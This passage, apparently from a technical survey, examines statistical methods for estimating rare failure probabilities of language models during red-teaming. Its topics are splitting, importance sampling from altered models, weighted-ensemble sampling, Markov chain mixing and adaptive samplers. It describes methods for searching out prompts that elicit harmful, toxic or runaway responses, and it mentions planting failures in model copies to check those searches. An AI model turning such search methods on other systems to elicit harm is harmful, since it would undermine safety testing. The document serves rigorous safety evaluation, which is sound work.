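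In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, a well-tilted sampler needed 28,000 independent draws to estimate the rate to within ±25%. A chain whose correlations shrink by 20% per step has an autocorrelation time of 9, so it would need about 250,000 steps. Splitting with the same correlations would need roughly 86,000 model calls, or somewhat more counting the correlation between levels. Both need far fewer model calls than the 61 million for direct sampling, and a splitting run can also process a whole population in parallel.

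### Splitting over prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used these settings in a method called RareTrap. A fixed rule turns 200 independent normal random numbers into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a second, "surrogate" model. Metropolis–Hastings changes the numbers, so the tester needs no access to the tested model beyond its responses. The failures were responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses consisting almost entirely of repetition.

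If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts fail, RareTrap stops and reports the direct estimate, whose relative standard error is then about 21% or less. This happened in 16 of 40 tests on open-weight models, and the others took between 1,900 and 3,700 model calls. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, 3,700 calls gave an estimate of 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ for responses of 20,000 tokens or more. The same number of direct samples would contain about one such response. Eshra and colleagues give no interval for the 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ estimate. In each of four configurations they checked against direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the direct 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover.

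The estimates apply only to the artificial prompts. Qwen3.8-27B had a repetition rate of 5.0% with one surrogate and 0.088% with another. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The surrogate defines D, so changing it changes the quantity being estimated. Eshra and colleagues say that neither kind of figure describes deployment.

Tied scores are another source of error. RareTrap's formula uses a factor of 0.1 for every completed level, even if ties let more than 10% of the population pass. If 15% pass at each of three levels, the estimate is 70% too low. Counting the actual survivors, as Parulekar and Liu do in their version of splitting, would fix this.

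### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu tested splitting on Wu and Hilton's rare-token benchmark, but varied the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. A small transformer represents the prompt as 512 numbers just before it scores the possible next tokens. The method searches for values of these numbers that would give the unwanted token the highest score.

Nobody has a formula for how these activations are distributed when prompts come from D, so Parulekar and Liu fitted a distribution, which they call a prior, to activations from 65,536 random prompts. After rescaling, they model the 512 coordinates as independent, each with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Splitting then estimates the failure probability under this fitted distribution. The population is 2,000, the top 40% survive each level, and each copy makes 900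 moves guided by the gradient of the prior. A probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

This creates two errors. The Monte Carlo error comes from a finite population and finite runs. With perfectly independent copies, the formula above gives an error of about 13% for a probability of 10⁻⁹, or 0.06 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. When Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on each of 264 tokens, the median standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 on that scale in every setting. The score's autocorrelation time within a level was 9 to 13 moves in the runs they displayed, so 900 moves should be plenty.

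The other error, which comes from the prior, was much larger. Its standard deviation across tokens was 0.7 to 3.1 on a log10 scale, or a factor of 5 to more than 1,000. Variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance. An interval based on repeated runs would therefore be narrow and often wrong by orders of magnitude, and a larger population would narrow it further without reducing the error from the prior.

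The shape of the prior's tails seems to explain some of the worst errors. For 12 tokens on the hexadecimal prompts, the standard prior gave one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low. A prior with lighter tails gave six such estimates, a normal prior gave eleven, and one with heavier tails gave none. A tester could check how much the estimate changes with different priors, but this wouldn't show which prior is right. The method may also find activations that no prompt could produce.

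Whether splitting outperforms the other methods depends on how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. Under the roughly symmetric loss described earlier, splitting did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD, the method that recombines parts of activations, on the two-layer model. Parulekar and Liu also used a loss that penalizes a tenfold underestimate about five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. Under that loss, QLD did best on all three models, with average losses of 8, 2,017 and 857, compared with 670, 20,500 and 4,547 for splitting, because its estimates tend to be too high. That bias may suit a tester who prefers false alarms to missed failures, but it doesn't make QLD more accurate.

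The advantage under the symmetric loss was no longer consistent across models once Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the noisiest reference probabilities, though it remained when they gave extra weight to the rarest of the remaining tokens. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, about three times as long as with Wu and Hilton's Markov chain, while QLD took 1.3 seconds.

### Rare responses to one prompt

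Three other methods from 2026 estimate θ(x), the failure rate for a single prompt, as Dorman and colleagues do with tilted response chains. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws independent responses from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered copy in many small steps. Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and use more of the sampling budget on responses whose openings seem likely to lead to a failure.

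| Method | Quantity estimated | Responses used | Comparison with direct sampling | Measure of precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a harmful response to each of 313 requests | 1,000 per request | Most estimates close to those from 10,000 direct responses | Average log ratio to the direct estimate |
| Yang and colleagues | Chance that a chosen token appears in a 50-token continuation | 38,400 for training, then about 1,100 | Direct sampling needs 92 million to be within a factor of ten in 95% of runs | 95th percentile of the log error |
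| Liu and colleagues | Chance of a toxic story continuation | 14,336 per run | Variance 2.2 times lower at best | Spread over 40 runs |

The second row is for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The first two measures of precision require a reference probability, which a tester looking for a new kind of rare failure won't have.

#### Importance sampling from an altered model

Let Q(y | x) be the altered model's distribution of responses. Each failing response gets the weight w = M(y | x)/Q(y | x), and the average of wJ over n responses estimates θ(x). The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every failing response that the original can. The tester can compute both probabilities exactly, so unlike a tilted chain, this method has no unknown constant to estimate. The responses need no burn-in and have no autocorrelation, so the standard error is the standard deviation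 of wJ divided by √n.

Angell and colleagues report that this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures because, at a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, their reference sample of 10,000 directly sampled responses contains one failure on average, which gives it a relative standard error of about 100%.

Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts. If r is the share of the altered model's responses that fail, then

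Var(θ̂)/θ(x)² = (1/n) · [ (1−r)/r + χ²/r ].

The first part shrinks as failures become more common. The χ² in the second part measures how unevenly the altered model raises the probabilities of different failing responses. It is zero if the model multiplies them all by the same factor.

A small χ² is hard to verify from the samples. Suppose the original model has two types of failure, each accounting for half of θ(x). The altered model fails half the time, but only one in 1,000 of its failures is of the second type. In 94% of runs with 128 responses, the second type never appears. The estimate is then about half the true rate, with a 95% interval of only about ±17%. The observed failures all have equal weights, so their weight-based ESS equals the number of failures. In the other runs, a single failure of the second type raises the estimate to about eight times the true rate. Yang and colleagues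 use a weight-based ESS to guide training, but warn that it can't be used to certify coverage of failures that haven't appeared.

Angell and colleagues address coverage partly by mixing the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's. This gives every possible failure some chance of being sampled, but it does little to prevent huge weights. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, each token can multiply the weight by up to 2, so the weight of a 100-token response can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰. Drawing half of the *complete* responses from the original model would be safer. If the weights were computed against the combined distribution, none could exceed 2, and the estimate would be at least about as precise as direct sampling with half as many responses.

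Yang and colleagues have stronger evidence for very rare events because they chose events whose probabilities they could calculate to within about 1%. For 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 responses after training typically gave an estimate within a factor of 15 of the calculated probability in 95% of runs. This is less precise than the stopping rules discussed earlier require, but direct sampling would almost always have returned zero. Across 80 events this rare, the method reduced computation by a median factor of 5,670, including training.

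For more common events, training can take more computation than it saves. One event required three words in order and had a probability of about 10⁻⁴. Sampling from the trained model took 113 times fewer responses than direct sampling but more than twice as much total computation.

Yang and colleagues also ran Dorman and colleagues' response chain with 1.38 times the compute of one of their own 128-response estimates. The chain recorded no hits for events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. This may be too little compute for a fair test, since the original experiment with the chain pooled about seven million completions. But the result suggests that training a sampling model can be a better use of a small computing budget, at least when there is a good training signal. Here the signal was the probability of the chosen token itself. A safety judge's verdict doesn't provide such a direct signal, and a substitute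 could miss whole types of failure, as a poor guiding score can in a response chain.

#### Weighted-ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues apply a form of splitting to partly written responses. The model writes many responses at once, pausing at set points. At each pause, the software groups the responses by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies or drops some so that each group has about the same number. It adjusts the responses' weights to keep each group's total weight unchanged. The method doesn't require a Metropolis–Hastings run because the model writes a new continuation for each copy.

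Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and five look promising. After the adjustment, 50 copies of promising responses have a weight of 0.001 each, and 50 ordinary ones have 0.019 each. If ten of the promising copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 1%. All ten may descend from the same opening, though, so they can't be treated as independent. An ordinary response that fails would add 19 times as much to the estimate as a promising one that fails, so poor grouping makes the estimate noisy but not biased. Liu and colleagues prove that the average over repeated runs is correct however the software forms the groups. They also prove a central limit theorem for large populations, provided every group keeps a fixed share of the responses.

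The measured gains were modest. For a toxic story continuation with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the most efficient version listed gave an average estimate of 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs. Liu and colleagues report a relative error of 4.2% for this average, but the estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of 2.00 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability being estimated. The reference probability is also uncertain by about 28%, because it comes from only about 13 failures in a million direct samples.

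Direct sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of 2.94 × 10⁻⁵, hence the 2.2-fold reduction in variance. By the same calculation, the method of Angell and colleagues did worse than direct sampling in this test, at 3.72 × 10⁻⁵. So did the older method from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which learns to predict which partial responses are promising, at 4.31 × 10⁻⁵. These results cover one prompt and one small model, and come from a team testing competing methods against its own, so they don't refute the savings that Angell and colleagues found on larger models.

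The same experiment shows how misleading an ESS can be. Random grouping had the highest reported ESS, 4,085, compared with about 750 for the best versions. Yet its estimate was zero in 91% of runs, and it had the largest variance.

### When to use these methods instead of a prompt chain

Splitting over prompts serves the same purpose as a tilted prompt chain, and is probably the better choice when the tester can draw prompts from D and has a graded score. It has no importance weights that can become uneven and no tilt to tune. A chain is still useful when the tester can compute the relative probabilities of prompts under D but can't sample from it, because splitting needs independent draws to begin. If searches over prompts keep finding no failures, the tester might consider splitting in activation space. This gives a rough probability but no failing prompts to examine, so it can't replace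 a chain run to collect examples.

The single-prompt methods are the natural choice for testing one particular request. If a tester averages the results over many prompts to estimate θ, differences between prompts may cause most of the error. In the earlier example where 2% of prompts fail half the time, knowing the exact failure rate of each of the 328 prompts, instead of drawing five responses to each, would reduce the half-width only from 0.83 to 0.76 percentage points.

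Among these methods, sampling from an altered model suits a tester who has the model's weights and some examples of the failure. The extra training used by Yang and colleagues becomes worthwhile at probabilities around 10⁻⁵, judging by their multi-word events. For failures that occur in a few percent of responses, direct sampling is enough. On one set of disinformation requests with a failure rate of 2.6%, Liu and colleagues report a spread of 0.52 percentage points from 1,024 responses, about the same as the standard error of 0.50 that direct sampling would have had.

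Weighted-ensemble sampling has an advantage when the definition of failure may change. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability of failure in one example from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. When they reused the old samples, three of the four weighted-ensemble versions gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference value on average, and the fourth was off by 14%. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low because its altered model had concentrated on the old failures and rarely produced the new ones.

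## Long prompts and separated failure regions: how dimension slows the chain

Markov chains are often said to slow down in high dimensions. In red-teaming, "dimension" can mean the number of reported rates, p, the prompt length, k, which counts the token positions the sampler can change, or the number of possible prompts, which is the vocabulary size raised to the power k. Only p appears in the minimum-ESS formula.

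The number of steps needed for each effective sample can grow linearly with k if the tokens are independent, and exponentially if they depend strongly on each other.

### Independent tokens

Suppose the k tokens are independent under the target distribution, and each step of the chain picks a position at random and redraws the token there from its exact target distribution. Wu and Hilton's sampler would work this way if the model's score were linear in the tokens. Let f be a sum of token scores, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

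1. One step replaces one of the k terms with an independent draw. Each term has a 1 − 1/k chance of surviving, so the correlation between f before and after the step is 1 − 1/k.
2. A term survives j steps with probability (1 − 1/k)ʲ, which is therefore the correlation at distance j.
3. These correlations add up to k − 1, so τ = 1 + 2(k − 1) = 2k − 1.

With a 32-token prompt, the chain thus takes 63 steps per effective sample, so it takes about 387,000 steps to reach the minimum ESS of 6,146 for one rate at ε = 0.05. Doubling the prompt length roughly doubles the number of steps.

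The largest autocorrelation time that any quantity can have in this chain is 2k − 1, and the verdicts may have a smaller one. Suppose a failure requires a particular rare token at each of four positions. Redrawing any of the four tokens then nearly always ends the failure, so in a 32-token prompt failures last about eight steps and τ is about 15.

The burn-in takes somewhat longer than one effective sample. The chain is fully independent of its starting prompt once it has redrawn every position, and the last few positions take the longest because by then most steps land on positions it has already redrawn. This is the coupon-collector problem, and the average wait for k tokens is k(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) steps, or about 130 steps for 32 tokens. After 260 steps, there is about a 1% chance that any original token remains.

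By this standard, Wu and Hilton's burn-in of 1,024 steps was more than long enough, and their 65,536 samples of a 33-token prompt would be equivalent to at least 1,000 independent draws from the tilted distribution. The models they tested were not linear, so the true number could be far lower.

### Step sizes in continuous spaces

The classical theory of high-dimensional chains mostly concerns random-walk Metropolis, which proposes a move by adding random noise to a list of d real numbers. As Sherlock and colleagues explain, the sampler accepts most small jumps but explores slowly with them, and it rejects most large ones. *Optimal scaling of the random walk Metropolis on elliptically symmetric unimodal targets* (2009) summarises the standard result. If the d numbers are independent and have the same distribution, the best jump size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and the sampler then accepts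 about 23.4% of proposals. With jumps of this size, a random walk needs a number of steps proportional to d to cover a fixed distance, which is the same linear growth as for independent tokens.

Using gradients reduces the slowdown. According to *Optimal scaling of random walk Metropolis algorithms with discontinuous target densities* (2012), the best jump size for a gradient-guided sampler with a normal target distribution shrinks only like d^(−1/6) once the chain has reached that distribution, but like d^(−1/4) if the chain starts at the peak. This theory is relevant to splitting in activation space, where the state is a list of numbers. When Parulekar and Liu tuned their method, the best random-walk settings typically had 2.1 times the loss of the best gradient-guided settings, despite making twice as many moves.

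The 23.4% rule does not carry over directly to prompts. *Optimal Scaling of Random-Walk Metropolis Algorithms on General Target Distributions* (Yang, Roberts and Rosenthal, 2019) calls the usual assumptions about the target unrealistic and extends the rule to some targets with dependent coordinates. But text does not allow arbitrarily small steps, because the smallest possible change replaces a whole token, which can reverse the meaning of a request. The closest equivalent to jump size is the number of tokens a proposal replaces. If each replacement independently has an 80% chance of being acceptable, proposals that replace four or five tokens change the most text per step on average, and the sampler accepts 41% or 33% of them. If the tokens are independent under the target distribution and each proposal redraws them exactly from that distribution, the sampler accepts every proposal.

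### When tokens depend on each other

Dependence between tokens can make the number of steps the chain needs grow exponentially with prompt length instead of linearly. Suppose each word of a k-word prompt can be in English or German, and each word in the minority language makes the prompt ten times less likely under the target. The sampler changes one word at a time, so to get from English to German it has to pass through a prompt that is half in each language. It therefore can't cross more often than it visits half-and-half prompts, and their share of the target is easy to calculate.

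| Prompt length k | Steps per effective sample with independent tokens | Minimum average number of steps between language changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 2,060 |
| 20 | 39 | 730,000 |
| 40 | 79 | 66 billion |

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which uses Metropolis–Hastings to improve a model's answers, similarly warns that mixing times can be exponential and that long sequences make the problem worse.

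*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) provides the nearest direct evidence. At each step, its chain hides a random token and redraws it from the predictions of a model such as BERT, which is trained to fill in blanks. Sana, Wolf and colleagues proved that if tokens influence each other weakly enough, the chain mixes in about k log k steps, as it does with independent tokens. For BERT, this condition held only at temperatures above 10, which are far too high for coherent text.

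They also proved that the chain can mix slowly at low temperatures. Consider a group of texts that the chain can leave only by replacing a token with one whose score is lower by at least Δ. If the group has at most half of the stationary probability, mixing at temperature T takes at least e^(Δ/T)/(4V) steps, where V is the vocabulary size. With 30,000 tokens and a temperature of 1, this minimum is about 4,000 steps when Δ is 20 and about 89 million when Δ is 30.

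In their experiments, BERT's text often moved away from its starting point much faster than the weak-influence theorem could guarantee. At a temperature of 1.4, the time to lose resemblance to the original passage grew like k log k. But a chain that has lost this resemblance may still be unable to reach some other texts. At a temperature of 1, Sana and colleagues found a trap, the set of 100-token texts that are at least 90% exclamation marks. They sampled 200 texts on its edge, and in every case the expected next step was towards more exclamation marks, which suggests that the time to escape grows exponentially with text length. Some chains also stayed close to one meaning for hundreds or thousands of steps.

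These chains had no red-teaming target, and BERT's predictions for different positions aren't consistent with a single distribution over texts. The experiments therefore show that token-by-token sampling can get stuck, but not how long a particular prompt sampler would take.

### A narrow interval around the wrong rate

Suppose the target is the reference distribution and has two equally likely regions, A and B, such as requests in two languages. The model fails on 1% of prompts in A and 10% in B, so the overall failure rate is 5.5%. Within each region, the verdicts have an autocorrelation time of 10 steps, but the chain takes a million steps on average to cross to the other region.

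After 100,000 steps, about 90% of chains have not crossed. Such a chain, if it started in A, typically gives a failure rate of 1.0% ± 0.2 percentage points, with an estimated ESS of about 10,000. It passes the relative-standard-deviation rule with ε = 0.05, even though its interval is far below 5.5%.

The true ESS is about 2.6. The difference between the regions accounts for only 3.9% of a verdict's variance, but this part of the variance has an autocorrelation time of about a million steps, which raises the overall τ to about 39,000. Reaching an ESS of 6,146 would take about 240 million steps.

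The tester can't see this in the output because every estimate of σ² measures deviations from the run's own average. If the chain has stayed in A, that average is near 1% and the verdicts contain no information about the other region. Longer batches or a different spectral window can't fix this, because they use the same verdicts.

Even a run that crosses can mislead. If the chain moves to B after 80,000 steps and stays there, its estimate will be about 2.8%. Batch means with the default batch length of √n, here 316 steps, gives a half-width of about 0.5 percentage points, so the interval still excludes the true rate. The formula treats the 316 batches as nearly independent, although the share of time in B depends on a single crossing. A plot of the failure rate over time would show the jump.

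Several chains can give the same wrong estimate if they start in the same place. Four chains that start in A have a 67% chance of all staying there for 100,000 steps. In a numerical example from Roy, four chains started at the same peak of a six-peaked target. The Gelman–Rubin statistics for the two coordinates fell below 1.1 within 3,000 steps, and every chain passed two standard tests that check a single run for drift. The estimated ESS of each 30,000-step chain was 412 to 469, which is modest but not alarming. But a method that compared the samples with the target's formula showed that they had missed 88% of the distribution. That method relies on numerical integration, which is impossible for prompts of realistic length.

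*Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) warns that chains over text can get stuck around one peak in this way. The same thing may have happened to the GPT-2 chains that Cao and colleagues suspect rarely visited the failing region.

### What theory can guarantee

Mathematicians describe a chain's speed by its spectral gap. A reversible chain on a finite set of prompts has a table of transition probabilities whose largest eigenvalue is 1. Let λ₂ be the second largest. *Exploiting Exact Conditionals Improves Conditioning* (2026) distinguishes the right spectral gap, 1 − λ₂, which limits the variance of averages, from the absolute gap γ, which also takes negative eigenvalues into account and limits the mixing time. For any quantity,

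τ ≤ (1 + λ₂)/(1 − λ₂).

With k independent tokens, λ₂ is 1 − 1/k and the bound on τ is 2k − 1. Sums of token scores reach this bound exactly. In the two-region example, the gap 1 − λ₂ is 0.000002 and the bound is about a million. The verdicts' τ of 39,000 is well below this because most of their variance is within the regions. *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions* (Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, 2009) notes that the gap is small whenever a chain rarely moves between regions that each have substantial probability.

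The mixing time is the number of steps after which, from any start, the chain's probability of being in any set of prompts is within 0.25 of the target's. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, give the standard limits:

(1/γ − 1) ln 2 ≤ mixing time ≤ (1/γ) ln(4/π_min),

where π_min is the probability of the least likely prompt. This is where the number of possible prompts matters. If the two-region target has 10⁹⁴ equally likely prompts, the mixing time is between about 347,000 and 109 million steps. The upper limit can be very loose. For 20 independent tokens it is about 4,400 steps, although the coupon-collector argument shows that 88 are enough.

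A tester who doesn't know the gap can't expect to estimate it from a run. Hsu and colleagues prove that for some chains this requires visiting every state many times, which is impossible with 10⁹⁴ prompts. Their method can put a valid confidence interval around the mixing time without prior knowledge, but for a prompt sampler the interval would be too wide to be useful. For samplers that aren't reversible, such as one that updates tokens from left to right, *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) replaces γ with a more complicated quantity, the pseudo-spectral gap.

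No efficient diagnostic is likely to detect convergence for every chain. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) shows that it is hard to decide whether a chain is close to its target by a given time or still far from it at some later time, even for a tester who knows the chain's rules, its starting point and an upper limit on its mixing time. This decision is as hard as a class of problems that complexity theorists believe have no efficient solution. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular prompt sampler could be easier to check.

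*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that guaranteeing a chain will eventually converge takes only mild conditions, like those that Jones assumes for finite spaces. But *MCMC-Based Inference in the Era of Big Data* (2015) calls this kind of guarantee misleading in high dimensions because the exponential convergence rate may become extremely slow.

Faulty software can also break the condition that the chain can reach every state. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes response samplers that rewrite the end of an answer only up to its current length, so answers can get shorter but never longer. In the paper's smallest example, two-token answers should make up a third of the samples, but the faulty chain eventually stops producing them. In a safety test, this fault could remove the long, detailed answers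 that a judge would count as failures. Letting every rewrite run to the same maximum length fixes it.

For some samplers, we can prove how much burn-in is enough. If every proposal is a fresh prompt from D and the tilt multiplies no prompt's probability by more than M, the chain's distribution after n steps is within (1 − 1/M)ⁿ of the target. Roy applies this kind of bound to an example with M = 2, where seven steps bring the distance below 1%. But if failures have a probability of 10⁻⁶ under D and make up half of the tilted distribution, M is at least 500,000, and the bound guarantees a distance below 1% only after at least 2.3 million steps. A proof for a sampler that edits prompts would have to account for every possible trap.

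### Searching for missed regions

The simplest check is to start chains in different places. Suppose two chains start in A and two in B, and none of them crosses. The estimates will be near 1% for the chains in A and 10% for those in B, a difference of about 28 standard errors. Comparing the estimates directly is better than relying on the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which would be only about 1.05, or 1.03 with the square root, below the common cutoff of 1.1. The statistic would be this low because yes/no verdicts vary so much within each chain that a tenfold difference in failure rates adds little to the total variance.

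Averaging the chains doesn't resolve their disagreement, because the average depends on how many chains the tester started in each region. Three starts in A and one in B, for example, would give 3.25%. The correct weights must come from crossings in both directions or from other knowledge of the target. Dispersed starts can also miss a region altogether. If a region has 1% of the target's probability and every prompt in it fails, it adds one percentage point to the failure rate, but 32 starts drawn at random from the target would all miss it 72% of the time.

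Larger moves can connect regions that single-token edits can't. In the two-region example, suppose one step in every hundred proposes a fresh prompt from D. Since D is also the target, the sampler accepts all of these proposals, and the verdicts' autocorrelation time falls from about 39,000 to about 17. This works far less well for a strongly tilted target because nearly every fresh prompt is ordinary, and the sampler will usually reject it. A tilted chain needs moves that preserve whatever makes the prompt score highly, such as translating it or putting the same request in a different format. The acceptance formula must then include the probability of the reverse move, which can be very small if translating the prompt back rarely restores the original wording.

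Tempering uses easier targets as a bridge. In parallel tempering, several chains run at once, each with a different tilt, and neighbouring chains occasionally propose to swap prompts. If the targets are proportional to D(x) exp(b·s(x)), the acceptance probability for a swap is

min{ 1, exp( (b₂ − b₁)[s(x₁) − s(x₂)] ) },

where b₁ and b₂ are the two tilts and x₁ and x₂ the current prompts. Theodoropoulos and colleagues use the same idea for responses, with targets that raise the model's probabilities to different powers. Swaps are almost free because the software has already computed the scores. A strongly tilted chain can then receive a prompt from a new region without having to cross the gap itself.

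The benefit of tempering depends on the flatter chains crossing between regions faster. If the flattest of five chains also needs a million steps to cross, the tester does five times the computation for very little gain. Woodard and colleagues prove that tempering mixes fast if every chain explores each region quickly, the flattest chain moves easily between regions, and neighbouring targets overlap enough. When D is easy to sample, the tester can meet the condition on the flattest chain by giving it fresh draws from D.

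If the regions have different shapes, Woodard and colleagues also require that no region's share become too small as the target flattens. Rare failures can easily violate this condition. Suppose two failing regions each have half of the tilted distribution, but one has a probability of 10⁻⁴ under D and the other 10⁻⁸. The flattest chain will enter the smaller region about once in 100 million draws, so tempering will probably miss it unless a series of increasingly high-scoring prompts leads there. For the three-state Potts model from physics, tempering takes exponentially long whatever temperatures the user chooses.

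A tester can also check the chain against the known frequency of a harmless feature, such as the prompt's language. If half of the prompts under D are in German and a chain aimed at D has produced only English, the chain has missed the German prompts, even if its estimated ESS is high. For a tilted chain, the tester can compare the reweighted share of German prompts with the known share. Each feature tests only for barriers between prompts that have it and prompts that don't.

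Planted failures test the search more directly. The tester sets aside known failing regions, or trains a copy of the model to fail on chosen kinds of prompt, and starts the chains elsewhere. If the chains find all 20 planted regions, the 95% upper limit on the chance of missing a given region is 14%, assuming the 20 outcomes are independent. That limit applies only to regions as large and as easy to reach as the planted ones, and testers can only plant failures they have already thought of.

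## Proposals that change during sampling

The standard errors for Markov chains all assume that the rule for choosing the next prompt stays the same throughout the run. After a few hundred prompts, testers know which edits tend to produce failures, and changing the rule to use this knowledge may help the sampler mix faster or find more failures. But a sampler that learns from its results is generally not a fixed Markov chain, because its next prompt depends on what it has learned as well as on the current prompt. The prompt and the learned settings together may form a Markov chain, but that chain need not have the intended target as its stationary distribution.

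If only the proposal changes, the failure rate θ and the target stay the same, but the sampler may no longer converge to that target. If the target changes, for example because the tester strengthens the tilt when failures are scarce, early and late samples need different weights. The tilts in the TinyStories experiment followed a fixed schedule that the analysis took into account. If the tested model or the judge changes, θ itself changes, and reweighting the prompts cannot correct for that.

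### Two valid rules that combine into a wrong one

Andrieu and Moulines (2006), in *On the ergodicity properties of some adaptive MCMC algorithms*, give a two-state example of what can go wrong when the proposal adapts. Suppose failures and passes are equally likely under the target. A rule that switches between them with probability 0.1 at every step preserves the 50% failure rate by symmetry, and so does a rule that switches with probability 0.9. Now suppose the sampler uses 0.1 after a failure and 0.9 after a pass. An attacker might well do something like this by making small edits to prompts that work and large changes to prompts that don't. If F is the long-run share of failures, moves in the two directions balance when

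0.1 × F = 0.9 × (1 − F), so F = 90%.

The tester could not detect the error from the output. Each verdict is a failure with probability 0.9 regardless of the previous one, so the verdicts are independent and the autocorrelation time τ is exactly 1. After 10,000 steps the tester would report 90% ± 0.6 percentage points with an ESS of about 10,000, and repeat runs would give similar estimates.

Choosing between the two rules by a coin flip would keep the target stationary. Roberts and Rosenthal (2005), in *Coupling and Ergodicity of Adaptive MCMC*, prove that this holds whenever the choice of rule is independent of the current state. The Metropolis–Hastings formula could also correct this example. The sampler proposes moves from pass to failure with probability 0.9 and the reverse moves with probability 0.1, so it would accept only one in nine proposed moves from pass to failure, and the share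 of failures would return to 50%.

That formula isn't enough when the proposal rule depends on earlier steps. Roberts and Rosenthal describe a sampler on four states in a row that applies the correct acceptance probability at every step. It proposes moves of one place after a rejection, and of one or two places after an acceptance. State 1 has a small probability ε, state 2 has probability ε³, and states 3 and 4 share the rest. From state 1, a one-place move can lead only to state 2. The sampler nearly always rejects that move, and the rejection limits the next proposal to one place again. With ε = 1%, the sampler spends about 95% of its steps at state 1, although that state's target probability is 1%.

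### Diminishing adaptation and containment

Roberts and Rosenthal prove that an adaptive sampler converges to its target if every rule it might use has that target as its stationary distribution and two further conditions hold.

- **Diminishing adaptation.** Compare the rules at steps n and n + 1. Take the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of next states, from any current state. This difference must converge to zero in probability.
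- **Containment.** Suppose the sampler froze its rule at step n. Count the further steps it would need for its distribution to come within ε of the target. For every ε, this number must stay bounded in probability, which means that for any small δ there is a fixed limit that the number exceeds with probability at most δ, at every n.

The first condition prevents the sampler from changing its rule faster than the chain can settle. The second prevents it from drifting towards rules under which the chain settles ever more slowly. The sampler may keep adapting forever, and its rule need not converge.

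With finitely many prompts and finitely many rules, each of which would converge on its own, containment holds automatically. This may not help a tester much, because the fixed limit could be millions of steps if one of the rules rarely crosses between separated regions. Containment also isn't strictly necessary. *The Containment Condition and AdapFail algorithms* (2013) gives the example of alternating between a good rule and standing still, which violates containment but converges at half speed. The conditions can be hard to check on unbounded spaces, so *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound* (2026) restates them in terms of distances between states and between settings, to make them easier to check.

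In the two-state example, the adaptation never diminishes. Suppose instead that the switching probability is 0.1 after a failure and 0.1 + 0.8/√n after a pass, where n is the step number. Both conditions now hold, and the chance of a failure converges to 50%, reaching 51.9% at step 10,000.

### From convergence to an error bar

A tester reports the average over the whole run, which includes the early steps, when the bias was larger. In the modified example, the average after 10,000 steps is about 53.5%, with a 95% half-width of about 2.8 percentage points. A longer run doesn't correct the interval's coverage, because the bias and the standard error both shrink like 1/√n. The sampler converges, but the usual central limit theorem around the true rate fails. About a third of the intervals contain the true rate of 50% after 10,000 steps, and the proportion falls towards 24% as the runs get longer.

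Andrieu and Moulines draw the same distinction in their theorems on samplers that adjust their settings in steps of decreasing size γₙ. They assume that all the rules in use converge exponentially fast at similar rates. For the average to converge with probability 1, they require Σ γₙ/n to be finite, but the settings need not converge. For a CLT, they require the settings to converge and Σ γₙ/√n to be finite. With steps of size 1/√n, only the first sum is finite. Replacing 1/√n with 1/n^0.7 in the example makes both sums finite, and coverage is then about 91% after 10,000 steps and rises slowly towards 95%.

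The kind of convergence also matters when a tester uses a stopping rule. Under diminishing adaptation and a uniform version of containment, Roberts and Rosenthal prove a weak law of large numbers: at any given large sample size, the average is probably close to the true value. They also construct a sampler that satisfies these conditions but whose average keeps returning to a wrong value. The sampler occasionally goes back to a bad adaptive rule for so long that the samples from that stretch outweigh all the earlier ones. A stopping rule could end the run during such a stretch.

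Even when a CLT holds, its variance can be random, because the proposal settings may converge to different values in different runs. Suppose half of all runs settle on a switching probability of 0.1 and the other half on 0.5. Both are valid, but τ is 9 in the first group and 1 in the second. Across runs, the error follows a mixture of two normal distributions, and a tester who plans a run using τ from an earlier one could have τ wrong by a factor of nine.

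*Kernel estimators of asymptotic variance for adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Atchadé, 2009) shows that spectral estimators in this setting still converge to the variance that applies to the particular run, under conditions similar to those of Andrieu and Moulines. An interval built from one run's output can therefore have the right coverage in the limit, although Atchadé warns that a random variance makes error harder to assess.

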